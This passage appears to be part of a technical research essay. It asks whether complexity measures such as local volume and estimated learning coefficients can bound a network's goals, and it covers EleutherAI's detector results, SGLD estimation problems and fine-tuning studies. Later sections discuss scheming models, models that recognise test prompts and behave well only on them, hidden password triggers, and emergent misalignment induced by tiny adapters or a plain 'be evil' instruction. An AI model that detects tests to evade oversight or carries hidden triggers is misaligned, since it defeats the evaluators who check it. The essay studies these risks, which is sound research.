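| Activations, compared with their nearest neighbours | 0.762 | 10 |
| Activations, by distance from the average | 0.741 | 10 |
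| Features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into simpler parts) | 0.737 | 10 |
| Distances along fixed weight directions | 0.572 | 10 |
| Local volume of each prompt | 0.380 | 8 |

A score of 0.380 means that Bob's prompts tended to have *larger* volumes than Alice's. Reversing the score would give 0.620, which is still well below the activation methods and would contradict the idea behind the test. The 0.380 average covers eight datasets instead of ten, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

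The test was hard for every method. EleutherAI had found that its detectors did poorly on this model outside arithmetic, and that on three datasets at least one of the two characters didn't behave as intended. Results also varied greatly between models. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one detector scored 0.908 with a Mistral model but 0.536 with Llama. Local volume might do better on another model, although the other methods faced the same difficulties.

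### Random networks

Another set of experiments concerned inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture to favour some functions over others. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) had reported that common architectures compute simple functions even before training, and that larger weights and extra layers make those functions more complex. If more complex functions have smaller local volumes, larger weights and extra layers should reduce local volume.

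EleutherAI varied the number of layers, the size of the weights and the activation function, and measured 100 random networks for each combination. It did not find the expected reductions. It then trained networks on modular addition. Volumes generally fell during training, but the final volumes did not seem to correlate well with how the networks learned. For example, networks with the activation functions ReLU and GELU had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

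These experiments make it harder to treat a network's local volume as a general measure of how complex its function is. EleutherAI concluded that no single number is likely to capture an architecture's inductive bias. The experiments do not settle whether training reaches solutions with probability proportional to their volume. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) examines that question using a different definition.

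### EleutherAI's decision to stop

After these results, EleutherAI said it had no current plans to continue research on local volume. It explained that individual weights are "inherently meaningless and uninterpretable" because together they form a complicated compression of the training data. People can read the data, so the group turned to data attribution, the study of how a model's behaviour would change if its training data changed. Its software library for this work, *Bergson*, followed in 2026.

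The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Individual activations are also hard to interpret, yet adding noise to them exposed the misaligned models. A measure of complexity also does not obviously need interpretable weights, since file compression works without anyone understanding the individual bits.

The failures might also come from the estimator. The documentation for EleutherAI's *Tyche* (2024), the software for measuring local volume, warns of "dramatic underestimates". Tyche's general interface for language models did not support importance sampling in April 2025, so the tests on LLaMA models may have used plain random directions. Those tests also covered only a few models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, and Clymer and colleagues caution that models that become misaligned without such training could differ.

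A more accurate estimator is possible in principle. Let K be the KL divergence from the trained network and Z(τ) the average of exp(−τK) over the prior. Z(τ) is a soft version of the local volume, since it counts weights fully where K is far below 1/τ and hardly at all where K is far above it. Its size in nats is

−log Z(τ) = ∫₀^τ ⟨K⟩ₜ dt,

where ⟨K⟩ₜ is the average of K when one samples weights with probability proportional to the prior times exp(−tK). The usual estimate of the LLC multiplies one such average by its τ. Adding up the averages from zero to τ also includes the constant that the LLC leaves out, and it doesn't require a straight line to every equivalent network. The drawback is the cost of running a separate sampler at many values of t. EleutherAI had begun writing software for this method, called Palamedes, but it was still unfinished in April 2025.

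## How reliable the estimates are for large models

Computing the integral that EleutherAI planned requires a sampler that can explore the weights around a trained network at many temperatures. Published estimates of the LLC already use such a sampler at a single temperature. There is evidence that it works for simple networks whose coefficients mathematicians have calculated, but the published values for language models are probably far from λ.

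### How the sampler works

The estimate described earlier is the inverse temperature τ times the average excess loss of weights sampled near the trained weights w*. Lau and colleagues write the sampling distribution as proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), where L is the average loss over n data points. Here nβ corresponds to τ, and the localization strength γ to 1/r². For example, if the trained network's loss is 2.30, the sampled weights have an average loss of 2.31, and nβ is 1,000, the estimate is 10.

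They draw the weight settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, it repeats the update

w ← w − (η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η × noise,

where η is the step size and the noise is a fresh standard bell-curve draw for every weight. The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss, and the second pulls them back towards w*. SGLD calculates the gradient ∇L on a small batch of data, so each step costs about as much as a training step. Older samplers need the gradient over the whole dataset.

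Theory recommends β = 1/log n. In Bayesian statistics, the free energy of a region of weight space is a score that combines fit and complexity, with lower scores favoured. To leading order, it is nL(w*) + λ log n. Draws at inverse temperature nβ have an average excess loss of about λ/(nβ), so n times their average loss is about nL(w*) + λ/β. This matches the leading-order free energy when β = 1/log n.

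### What the settings change

In practice, each of these settings changes the estimate, though none would matter in the limit of infinitely many data points and a perfect sampler.

On a quadratic loss, γ/(nβ) is the threshold α below which curvatures barely count. If γ is too small, nothing keeps the draws near the trained network. If it is very large, the draws come almost entirely from the bell curve and barely depend on the loss.

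The length of the chain (the sequence of SGLD updates) sets another threshold, because the weights start at w* and need time to spread out. Ji and colleagues derive the exact result for a quadratic loss with noiseless gradients. The table shows the results of their formula for two directions, with η = 10⁻⁵ and no localization. Both have positive curvature μ, so each should contribute 0.5.

| Steps averaged | Contribution if nβμ = 1,000 | Contribution if nβμ = 10 |
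|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

After 100 steps, the estimate still includes almost nothing from the flatter direction. Larger steps would speed up sampling there, but the chain diverges in any direction where the step size η exceeds 4/(nβμ), so the steepest direction limits the step size in every direction. A network whose curvatures span many orders of magnitude therefore needs either very long chains or a sampler that adapts its steps to each weight.

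The estimate can be negative, which is impossible for λ itself, if w* is not quite at a minimum. Suppose the loss is ½(u − 0.2)² and the trained weight is at u = 0, where the loss is 0.02 above its minimum. With nβ = γ = 100, the draws drift towards the minimum and the estimate is −1.25, although the true coefficient is 0.5. Large networks rarely finish training exactly at a minimum. Replacing the training loss with the KL divergence from the trained network's own predictions avoids the problem because this divergence is always lowest at w*.

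### Networks with known coefficients

The best test of an estimator is a network whose λ researchers can calculate. Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices with no activation functions between them, are the main large example. This is equivalent to multiplying the input by a single matrix, but many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the model is singular.

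Suppose, for example, that a network multiplies its input by a 2 × 2 matrix A and then by a 2 × 2 matrix B, and the right output is always zero. A regular model with the same eight weights would have λ = 4. If A is invertible, zero loss requires B = 0, which constrains four directions and gives λ = 2. If A and B both have rank one, the loss is zero whenever B maps every output of A to zero. These settings form a five-dimensional surface (three numbers specify A, and two more specify B), which leaves three constrained directions, so λ = 3/2.

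Miki Aoyagi published exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks in 2024. Lau and colleagues report that their estimator was accurate on such networks with up to 100 million weights, which is good evidence that SGLD can find a coefficient far below half the weight count in a large model. But deep linear networks can only represent linear functions, and their flat directions come from one well-understood source, so this result doesn't establish that the same sampler, with a few hundred steps, is accurate for a transformer trained on text.

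For ordinary networks, the available checks show only whether the estimates move in the expected direction. In experiments on ResNet18, Lau and colleagues raised the learning rate, reduced the batch size or increased the momentum, all of which usually favour simpler solutions. The estimated LLC fell and test accuracy rose, even though most of the training losses were almost zero. A measure of complexity should show this trend, but many wrongly scaled measures would show it too.

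### The Pythia estimates

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of the models in their compression experiments using Pythia's training text. They set γ = 300 and nβ = 30 and ran four chains, each with 200 steps for the smaller models and 100 steps for those with at least a billion weights. Each step used 32 passages of 2,048 tokens, so an estimate for a large model used about 26 million tokens. They adapted the step size to each weight and lowered the overall step size for larger models, from 10⁻³ for the smallest to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory.

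Urdshals and colleagues give three warnings about the results. The theorems that justify SGLD assume conditions, such as long chains and steps that shrink over time, some of which fail for neural networks. The estimates also vary with temperature, even though multiplying by nβ should cancel out its effect. Finally, they list as unrealistic the estimates themselves, which are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights.

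The choice of nβ is hard to justify theoretically. If each of the roughly 1.5 × 10⁸ passages in Pythia's training text is a data point, the theoretical value, n/log n, is about 8 million. The setting nβ = 30 corresponds to a dataset of about 150 passages. Urdshals and colleagues say that the theoretical β was too small for stable estimation. That makes sense if n is the batch size, since 32/log 32 is only about 9.

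More worryingly, an estimate of 300 at the same setting, nβ = 30, means that the sampled networks' average loss was 10 nats higher than the trained network's, because the estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's 50,304 possible tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. An estimate of 100 would still mean a rise of 3.3 nats, far more than the 0.5 nats that the compression experiments allowed.

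If the sampled networks do little better than guessing, the estimate mostly measures how far the trained network's loss is below the loss from guessing. A network with a loss of 2.5 nats would get an estimate of about 30 × (10.8 − 2.5) ≈ 250, whether it had 14 million weights or 6.9 billion. The estimate would also rise during training as the network's loss fell. Both effects match the reported pattern.

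This is an inference from the settings, and Urdshals and colleagues don't report it. It assumes that L is the average loss per token, as their paper defines it. If the code instead summed the loss over a whole passage, a rise of 10 nats would be only 0.005 per token. Anyone publishing an LLC estimate could settle this by also reporting the average sampled loss.

### How far the draws move

Ji and colleagues measured this kind of movement directly in Pythia-1B. They ran SGLD on five components and on the whole model at four points in training, with two chains for each combination. They also defined a region where the model's predictions on their bracket-matching task stay almost the same. In this region, the KL divergence from the trained model is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than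 half of its typical weight size.

| SGLD settings | Movement, relative to typical weight size | Chains ending inside the region | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ of 0.1 or less, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, η = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, η = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 |
| γ = 10⁶, η = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 |

The second and third rows use the default settings of the standard software library. Noise causes nearly all of the weights' movement. After 160 steps with η = 10⁻⁵, it moves each weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.04, roughly three times the size of a typical weight. In the first row's experiments, the gradient contributed only about a hundred-thousandth as much to each step as the noise did. The whole model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 nats to 10.56, close to random guessing.

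At the default settings, many of the estimates were also negative, with a median of −172 for the second row. The gradient was strong enough there to fine-tune the model on the small batch of bracket strings, which lowered its loss below the starting value.

Stronger localization doesn't make the method reliable. Limiting the weights' movement to 5 per cent of their typical size requires a localization strength γ of about 700,000. The loss gradient is then negligible, so the chain samples from the localization term's bell curve, and the samples contain almost no information about the loss.

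Ji and colleagues did not test the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used, and the adaptive step sizes in those runs make the distances hard to compare. But the settings don't look safer than the ones Ji and colleagues tested. For Pythia-1B, Urdshals and colleagues used η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 100 steps, which would move each weight by about 0.055 in plain SGLD. Their localization would not have prevented this, because at γ = 300 its bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.058.

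### What remains inside the region

To avoid the problem, Ji and colleagues discarded draws that left the region and calculated the effect of curvature separately. The estimate inside the region was almost exactly half of N_eff, and it grew faster and faster as the threshold fell. Up to τr² = 10⁶, each tenfold increase in τr² multiplied the count by about 4. The next two increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4, as the sampler began to detect a huge number of tiny curvatures.

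The count is precise, varying by only about 1.4 per cent across repeated measurements with different random vectors. But the choice of τr² lacks a justification, and a hundredfold change in it can change the count more than fiftyfold.

Ji and colleagues had the same difficulty with a more careful sampler, a Metropolis method, which sometimes rejects a proposed move so that the draws follow the intended distribution exactly in the long run. They sampled seven components at several temperatures and radii, using both the real loss and its quadratic approximation. In 405 of 630 comparisons, both sets of chains agreed well enough to pass the standard tests. The failures were concentrated at the largest radius and at τ of 10⁵ or more, where the steepest directions force small steps. The definition of λ concerns the limit of large τ, so the sampler becomes unreliable at the values of τ that matter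 most.

Half of N_eff is below λ at any minimum, whatever the threshold, so the curvature counts give a lower bound on λ. The published medians imply a count of roughly 2,000 for a typical attention head in the fully trained Pythia-1B at τr² = 10⁶. Letting the model's other weights vary too cannot reduce the number of curved directions, and adding other text to the data cannot reduce λ as long as the bracket strings still occur with positive probability.

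So the whole model's λ should be at least about 2,000, if we measure excess loss as the KL divergence from the model's own predictions. This lower bound is several times higher than an estimate in the hundreds, even though it comes from only one attention head and one artificial task. The only general upper limit is half the number of weights, or about 500 million for a one-billion-weight model, so the evidence leaves a range from thousands to hundreds of millions.

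### Trends within one model

An estimator can give the wrong values and still rank networks correctly, and Urdshals and colleagues take this view of their own results. They compare checkpoints of a single model under fixed settings, hypothesizing that temperature doesn't distort such comparisons. The correlation with quantization gives this approach some support.

Ji and colleagues found that rankings can stay nearly the same even when the scale of the estimates is far off. In their SGLD runs, averaging only the last 60 draws instead of all the steps raised the estimates by a factor of about 1.9, but the two rankings of the 144 components had a correlation of 0.994. The chains had not settled, since the loss was still rising during those last 60 draws in about 90 per cent of cases. With the Metropolis sampler, doubling the temperature setting τ or the radius setting r also left the rankings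 nearly the same, although the estimates grew in proportion to τr².

Trends over training are less reliable because they also depend on the units used to measure movements of the weights. For the third feed-forward block of Pythia-1B, the estimate at small τr² is proportional to the sum of the block's curvatures. When Ji and colleagues measured every checkpoint in units of the final weight sizes, half of this sum fell from 1.395 at step 512 to 0.506 at the end of training. In units of the weight sizes at each checkpoint, it rose from 0.080 to 0.506. The results differ because the weights grew during training, so a movement of 10 per cent of their size is larger at the end than at step 512. Both choices of units are reasonable, but they give opposite answers about whether the block became more complex.

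The estimates were also inconsistent at identifying which components most affect a model's predictions. Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. On artificial bracket strings, the rank correlation between this change and the estimated LLC was 0.64. On brackets in natural text it was 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was −0.18.

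The drop may exaggerate the problem, because the natural sample contained only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when the noise had the same absolute size on every weight instead of being scaled to each matrix. The amount of noise also differed between the two versions, so the change of units may not explain the whole rise.

SGLD runs that leave the region can still measure something useful. Ji and colleagues trained a simple decoder to read from the model's activations how far back the last unmatched bracket was. The SGLD estimates rose over training along with the decoder's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.46 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. None of the measurements inside the region tracked the decoder's accuracy as closely. But changes in the estimates and in accuracy from one checkpoint to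 the next had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates did not indicate when the model learned the feature.

Rankings and trends could help researchers decide which checkpoint to examine. They cannot bound a network's goals, because knowing that one checkpoint has a higher coefficient than another isn't enough to work out how many bits either one needs.

### Two thousand bits or a billion

For Pythia 31M, researchers have published both kinds of estimate. The local volume found by Scherlis and Belrose corresponds to about 1.2 × 10⁹ bits at a tolerance of 0.01 nats. If the LLC is 300, which is typical of the published values, the leading term at the same tolerance is

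300 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 300 × 6.64 ≈ 2,000 bits.

These figures differ by a factor of 600,000. Much of the difference comes from the constant in the volume law, which local volume includes and λ log₂(1/ε) leaves out.

We can remove the constant by comparing how quickly the two estimates grow as the tolerance ε tightens. If the local volume shrinks as ε^(n/2) from ε = 1 down to 0.01, where n is now the number of weights, the tolerance accounts for about 100 million bits and the constant for the other 1.1 billion, or about 35 bits per weight. Making the tolerance ten times stricter adds about 51 million bits to the local volume estimate, but only about 1,000 to an estimate based on an LLC of 300. The two growth rates therefore still differ by a factor of about 50,000.

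Other differences of definition could explain part of this:

- **What counts as a change.** Local volume uses the KL divergence from the trained network's predictions, while the Pythia estimates use the training loss. A change that makes some predictions better and others worse can leave the average loss the same but always increases the KL divergence.
- **Which weights count.** The volume law includes curved valleys, which local volume leaves out.
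- **Which tolerance applies.** At ε = 0.01, the volume may shrink at a different rate than in the limit that defines λ.

The errors probably matter more. The local volume estimator tends to produce a slope of half the number of weights, whatever the true shape. The SGLD estimator can instead return values that are far too low. To return half the number of weights, 15.5 million, at nβ = 30, it would need sampled networks whose average loss was about 500,000 nats above the trained network's. A network that guesses is only about 8 nats worse than the trained one. So at this temperature the estimator would return a value in the hundreds even if the true coefficient were in the millions.

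A fair comparison would use the same network, the same measure of change and the same tolerance. Sampling networks whose excess loss is about 0.01 requires nβ ≈ λ/0.01, which is 30,000 if λ is 300 and 100 million if λ is a million. The integral that EleutherAI planned would then give the total number of bits. Until someone computes it successfully, 2,000 bits is not a safe upper bound for Pythia 31M.

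### Frontier models

Ji and colleagues put the upper end of the size range for these methods at the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia and a 9-billion-weight reward model (a network that scores other models' answers). The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion weights. Estimates from small models give little basis for extrapolating to that size, because the published estimates were in the hundreds even though model size varied 500-fold.

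The main obstacle to reliable estimates for large models is that nobody knows which settings would make the result correct. Computing power is a smaller problem. At 16 bits per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, so they need at least 15 GPUs of the kind used for Pythia. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights, one estimate for a model of this size with the Pythia settings would take about 500 GPU-hours. Chains of 10,000 steps instead of 100 would take about 50,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot but still small compared with training such a model.

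The sampler adds noise to a model's weights, so only the developer can run it on a model with closed weights. Outsiders would have to trust the reported estimate. They would also need to know the temperature, localization, chain length, step size and units, since a developer could lower the estimate by changing any of them. A bound intended to reassure regulators would need a fixed protocol and an independent evaluator with access to the weights.

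Many of the largest models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A small change in the router's weights can send a token to a different expert, abruptly changing the prediction for that token. If moving the weights a distance |w| in some direction switches a share of tokens proportional to |w|, the average KL divergence also grows in proportion to |w|. The divergence then stays below ε on an interval whose length is proportional to ε, so this direction contributes 1 to the exponent, compared with 1/2 for a direction in which the divergence grows quadratically.

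The volume law assumes a smoother kind of loss, so its guarantees no longer apply, and the exponent could in principle exceed half the number of weights. SGLD would also be inaccurate in these directions, because the gradient for any one batch doesn't include the jumps. If the router sends an expert only one token in 10,000, the expert's curvatures in the average loss are about 10,000 times smaller than if it processed every token, so an estimate with a fixed threshold may leave it out almost completely.

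Post-training by reinforcement learning raises a problem with the theory itself. In pretraining, nL is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, so one can convert it into a code length or a Bayesian score. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead. One can still define an exponent for the shortfall from the highest reward, but this shortfall isn't a number of bits. Its scale is also arbitrary, since doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy but affects the sampler in the same way as doubling nβ. Urdshals and colleagues think it plausible that the loss and the LLC remain useful after such training, but they call this an open question.

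The KL divergence offers a partial way around this, since it measures how far a changed model's answers depart from the trained model's answers, regardless of how training produced them. It also suits the purpose better than reward, because it can distinguish two very different ways of solving a task even when a grader gives both full marks. The resulting coefficient would describe the trained model on a chosen set of prompts, but it would no longer measure how much information the model took from its training data.

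## Whether a short description rules out rival goals

Suppose researchers solved all these measurement problems and showed that a code of at most B bits describes a network's behaviour on every input, not only on inputs like the training data. They would still need to defend the third premise, that a short description excludes rival goals. A short description excludes some goals, but mostly not the ones people worry about.

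### What the count excludes

By the counting argument for codes, at most 2ᴮ behaviours can have codes of B bits or fewer. The length of a network's code can also rule out individual objectives. Anyone who has the network's B-bit code and a fixed rule for picking the objective that best predicts a behaviour can recover the network's objective. Describing that objective therefore takes at most B bits plus the length of the rule, which is the same for every network, so any objective that needs more bits is ruled out.

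The bound is most useful against objectives that contain long arbitrary lists. A rival objective might treat 20,000 customers well or badly according to a table of coin tosses, one for each customer. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ such tables. If B is 11,400 bits (the value of λ log₂ n for a Pythia model, without its unknown constant), networks with codes that short can follow at most one in 2⁸⁶⁰⁰ of them. Following a typical table while treating 5 per cent of the customers wrongly still takes about 14,300 bits, so the bound still excludes it. At 11 per cent it takes about 10,000 bits, and the bound no longer excludes it.

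A trustworthy bound of 11,400 bits would rule out one worrying kind of model, which could pass its safety tests by remembering which prompts are tests and behaving well only on those. To recognise 10,000 arbitrary prompts, while mistaking no more than one in a thousand others for a test, such a model needs at least about 100,000 bits of memory. The bound would also rule out a network that has no general policy and stores a separate response for each of many thousands of situations. These two cases are the strongest support for the third premise, and they fit DeMoss and colleagues' finding that compressed size separated their memorising networks from the ones that generalised.

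The protection disappears if the list has a pattern. For example, if test prompts are unusually tidy or mention an implausible company, a model can recognise them with a short rule instead of a list.

### What the count leaves

With B = 11,400 bits, about 10³⁴³⁰ codes remain. That many bits could store seven English sentences of 200 characters each. Cutting B to 100 bits would still leave about 10³⁰ codes. The 11,400 figure is also unrealistically favourable. The best code that anyone might actually build for a model with 6.9 billion weights would use one bit per weight, which leaves a number of codes two billion digits long.

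Which objectives a bound allows matters more than how large the bound is. If the intended objective takes G bits to describe, the bound must be at least G bits for the network to have that objective, so it cannot rule out any objective with a shorter description.

CoinRun shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose that under some agreed code the candidate objectives have these lengths:

| Objective | Bits | Allowed by a 15-bit bound | Allowed by an 8-bit bound |
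|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 6 | yes | yes |
| Go to the wall | 9 | yes | no |
| Reach the coin | 10 | yes | no |
| Move right, except in levels with more than nine enemies | 25 | no | no |

The description lengths are invented, but as long as "move right" is shorter than "reach the coin", any upper bound on length that allows "reach the coin" also allows "move right".

A lower bound on the description length of a network's goal would exclude proxies with shorter descriptions. But a lower bound for the whole network doesn't exclude them, since the extra bits could describe how it recognises walls and enemies instead of its objective.

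Many of the rival goals that alignment researchers discuss have short descriptions. "Get a high reward in this episode", "say what the evaluator would approve of" and "gain power" each take a few words, whereas nobody has written down what people value in so few. A hidden trigger also adds little to the length of a description. A random 128-bit password that switches on a different objective adds 128 bits plus the length of that objective, but a tester might need about 2¹²⁸ guesses to find it.

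### Pointing at a concept

"Gain power" is a short description only for a reader who already knows what power is. Defining power from scratch, in terms of pixels or tokens, could take millions of bits. Every goal about the world would then have a long description, including the goals people fear, so the bound might still seem to rule those out.

A short description doesn't rule out rival goals, because the network already has to represent the concepts those goals refer to. A model trained on human text needs some representation of power, profit, honesty and approval to predict what people write about them. It can then specify an objective by pointing to one of these representations. Pointing to one of a million concepts takes log₂ 1,000,000 bits, or about 20. Combining three concepts takes about 60 bits, plus a few more to state how they fit together. Reversing an objective, such as from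 seeking cheese to avoiding it, takes one bit.

Suppose a B-bit code describes a network that pursues the intended objective through such a pointer. The same code, followed by an instruction to replace the pointer, describes a network with the same abilities and a different objective. The instruction adds about 20 bits, plus a fixed number to locate the pointer. If the code stored the old pointer separately, the new one could overwrite it without making the code longer. So a bound that exceeds B by a few dozen bits allows a rival for each of the million concepts. The estimates in the literature have errors of at least thousands of bits.

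Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses how much these differences matter for one kind of rival, the schemer, a model that performs well in training specifically to gain power later. Some people argue that a preference for simplicity would favour schemers, because a wide range of goals would motivate scheming and training could settle on an especially simple one. Carlsmith thinks schemers' goals probably can be simpler in some sense, but he gives the argument little independent weight. Both schemers and non-schemers need detailed representations of concepts like honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer saves bits only on how it uses or points to a concept.

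If a network has a million concepts and pointers of equal length, each pointer takes about 20 bits, so pointing to the schemer's goal saves nothing over pointing to another concept. If the pointer to the schemer's goal had nearly zero length, it would save at most about 20 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight for memorised strings, and at that rate about six weights could store 20 bits.

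Carlsmith guesses that a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs any such saving. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking for opportunities to escape. He doesn't treat this extra reasoning as decisive, since he still puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level and was trained with standard methods.

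If schemers have only a tiny simplicity advantage, we have less reason to expect training to produce them on that account, but we also can't expect to detect them by measuring description length. The extra reasoning that scheming requires may not make them detectable either, because much of what it adds is running time. A program that counts to a trillion is hardly longer than one that counts to ten. Similarly, a network that already plans ahead could apply the same machinery to its own training, using few extra bits but more computation. Carlsmith's suggestions for putting schemers at a disadvantage, such as putting models under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read, act on this computation. Local volume could therefore reveal scheming only if the extra reasoning needs new machinery and not just more time.

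### How few numbers redirect a network

If the pointer argument is right, a change that is tiny compared with a capable network can alter what the network does across many situations. Fine-tuning experiments support part of this prediction.

The early evidence concerned efficiency rather than goals. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with over 300 million weights, but restricted the changes to a random subspace of its weight space. Adjusting about 200 numbers was enough to reach 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on a paraphrase-recognition task. The number of dimensions needed to reach that 90 per cent is called the task's intrinsic dimension.

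Most later work uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose width is the rank. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, a rank-1 adapter trains 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number much further. Its method takes the strongest directions of each weight matrix, mixes them using fixed random matrices, and trains only the mixing coefficients. All layers can share the same coefficients, so the number of trained values can fall to one.

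Reinforcement learning on school-level word problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, from 76 to 91 per cent by training 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 208 bits, less than two billionths of the 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits in the network's weights. Training a single number raised accuracy by 4 percentage points from the same starting point, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent.

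These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. In Morris and colleagues' comparison on harder material, the same model is listed as starting at 88.2 per cent on the word problems instead of 76, so part of the 15-point gain may depend on the prompt or the test method. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is probably a better guide. Training 13 numbers raised it from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2, so 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Llama models improved less, and barely at all with fewer than five numbers.

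Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tried the method on ten models from four families, with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. They replaced gradients with a search that proposes values for the trained numbers, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses the counts to choose the next values. With one to four trained numbers, the search matched or exceeded gradient-based training of the same numbers. For the larger models, it passed the gradient method's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers on average, while the gradient method used 101,000. Each answer is right or wrong, so the search had received at most about 2,000 bits of feedback by then.

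Better arithmetic hardly counts as a new objective. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer answers. They add that their results cover only mathematics. The experiments show that a few hundred bits can select a different mode of behaviour when the network already contains it. The best evidence on whether this extends to something more like a goal is emergent misalignment.

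### Emergent misalignment at low rank

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the adapter's rank while keeping the training data the same. They asked each fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B eight open-ended questions many times, and another language model judged whether the answers were coherent and misaligned.

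The table includes their results with the earlier ones. If every weight has the same precision, the share of weights is also the share of bits. The adapter sizes follow from the models' published dimensions, assuming the adapters in the 32-billion-weight model covered every linear layer.

| Model | Numbers trained | Per billion weights | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | about 200 | about 600 | 90% of full performance on paraphrases |
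| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 1.7 | 76% to 91% on word problems |
| Qwen2.5-32B, rank 1 | 8.4 million | 260,000 | 10.4% misaligned answers |
| Qwen2.5-32B, rank 8 | 67 million | 2 million | 7.4% misaligned answers |
| Qwen2.5-32B, rank 32 | 270 million | 8 million | 5.1% misaligned answers |
| Qwen2.5-32B, rank 64 | 540 million | 16 million | 1.3% misaligned answers |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all weights | 33 billion | 1 billion | 0.3% misaligned answers |

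So the smallest change had the broadest harmful effect. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation closely resembles the pointer argument. They propose that a high-rank adapter has enough freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, but a rank-1 adapter doesn't, so training uses a "persona" already in the model that is generally malicious and therefore also writes bad code. Their measurements of the weights agree with this. Adapters trained on insecure code changed the weights along the persona's direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with about 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

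If this is right, limiting the size of a change can favour a rival goal. The narrow behaviour in the training data needed more bits than the broad one, because the broad one was already in the network.

But the evidence for this pattern is thin. The peak at rank 1 did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank. At rank 32, a separate set of runs gave 3.4 per cent instead of 5.1, so the individual rates are rough. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports noisy results and statistically significant misalignment even at high ranks, which a shortage of capacity alone would not explain. The training data matter at least as much as the rank. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights on openly harmful medical advice instead of code,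 about 22 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

Much smaller adapters can also cause misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix of that model has at most about 19,000 trainable numbers, or 1.3 for every million weights in the model. The forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports misaligning a 32-billion-weight coding model by adapting a single layer.

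Rao and colleagues also warn that such results are fragile. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and then to resist further misalignment. But the good advice was much longer than the bad advice, and after they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

### Upper bounds on the cost of a rival

All of these adapters are far larger than a 20-bit pointer. At 16 bits per number, the rank-1 adapter for the 32-billion-weight model takes 134 million bits and the single-matrix adapter takes about 300,000. These sizes are upper bounds on the length of the shortest description of the change, which is often shorter than the adapter's file.

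*One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes an experiment that gives a much lower figure. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a network's activations. In the experiment, a vector optimised to make a model produce malicious code on a single example also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Someone who already has the model and the optimisation program could recompute the vector from that example. A 200-token example at 17 bits per token would take 3,400 bits.

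A plain instruction can take even fewer bits to describe. To select their test questions for *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) told a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to be evil and gave it 2,000 randomly chosen user prompts. On 822 of them, or 41 per cent, its answer scored above 50 on a 100-point scale of evil. Putting a fixed 200-character instruction in front of every input lengthens a network's description by at most about 1,600 bits. Under a behavioural definition of goals, the networks with and without the instruction to be evil have nearly the same abilities but, on many questions, opposite aims.

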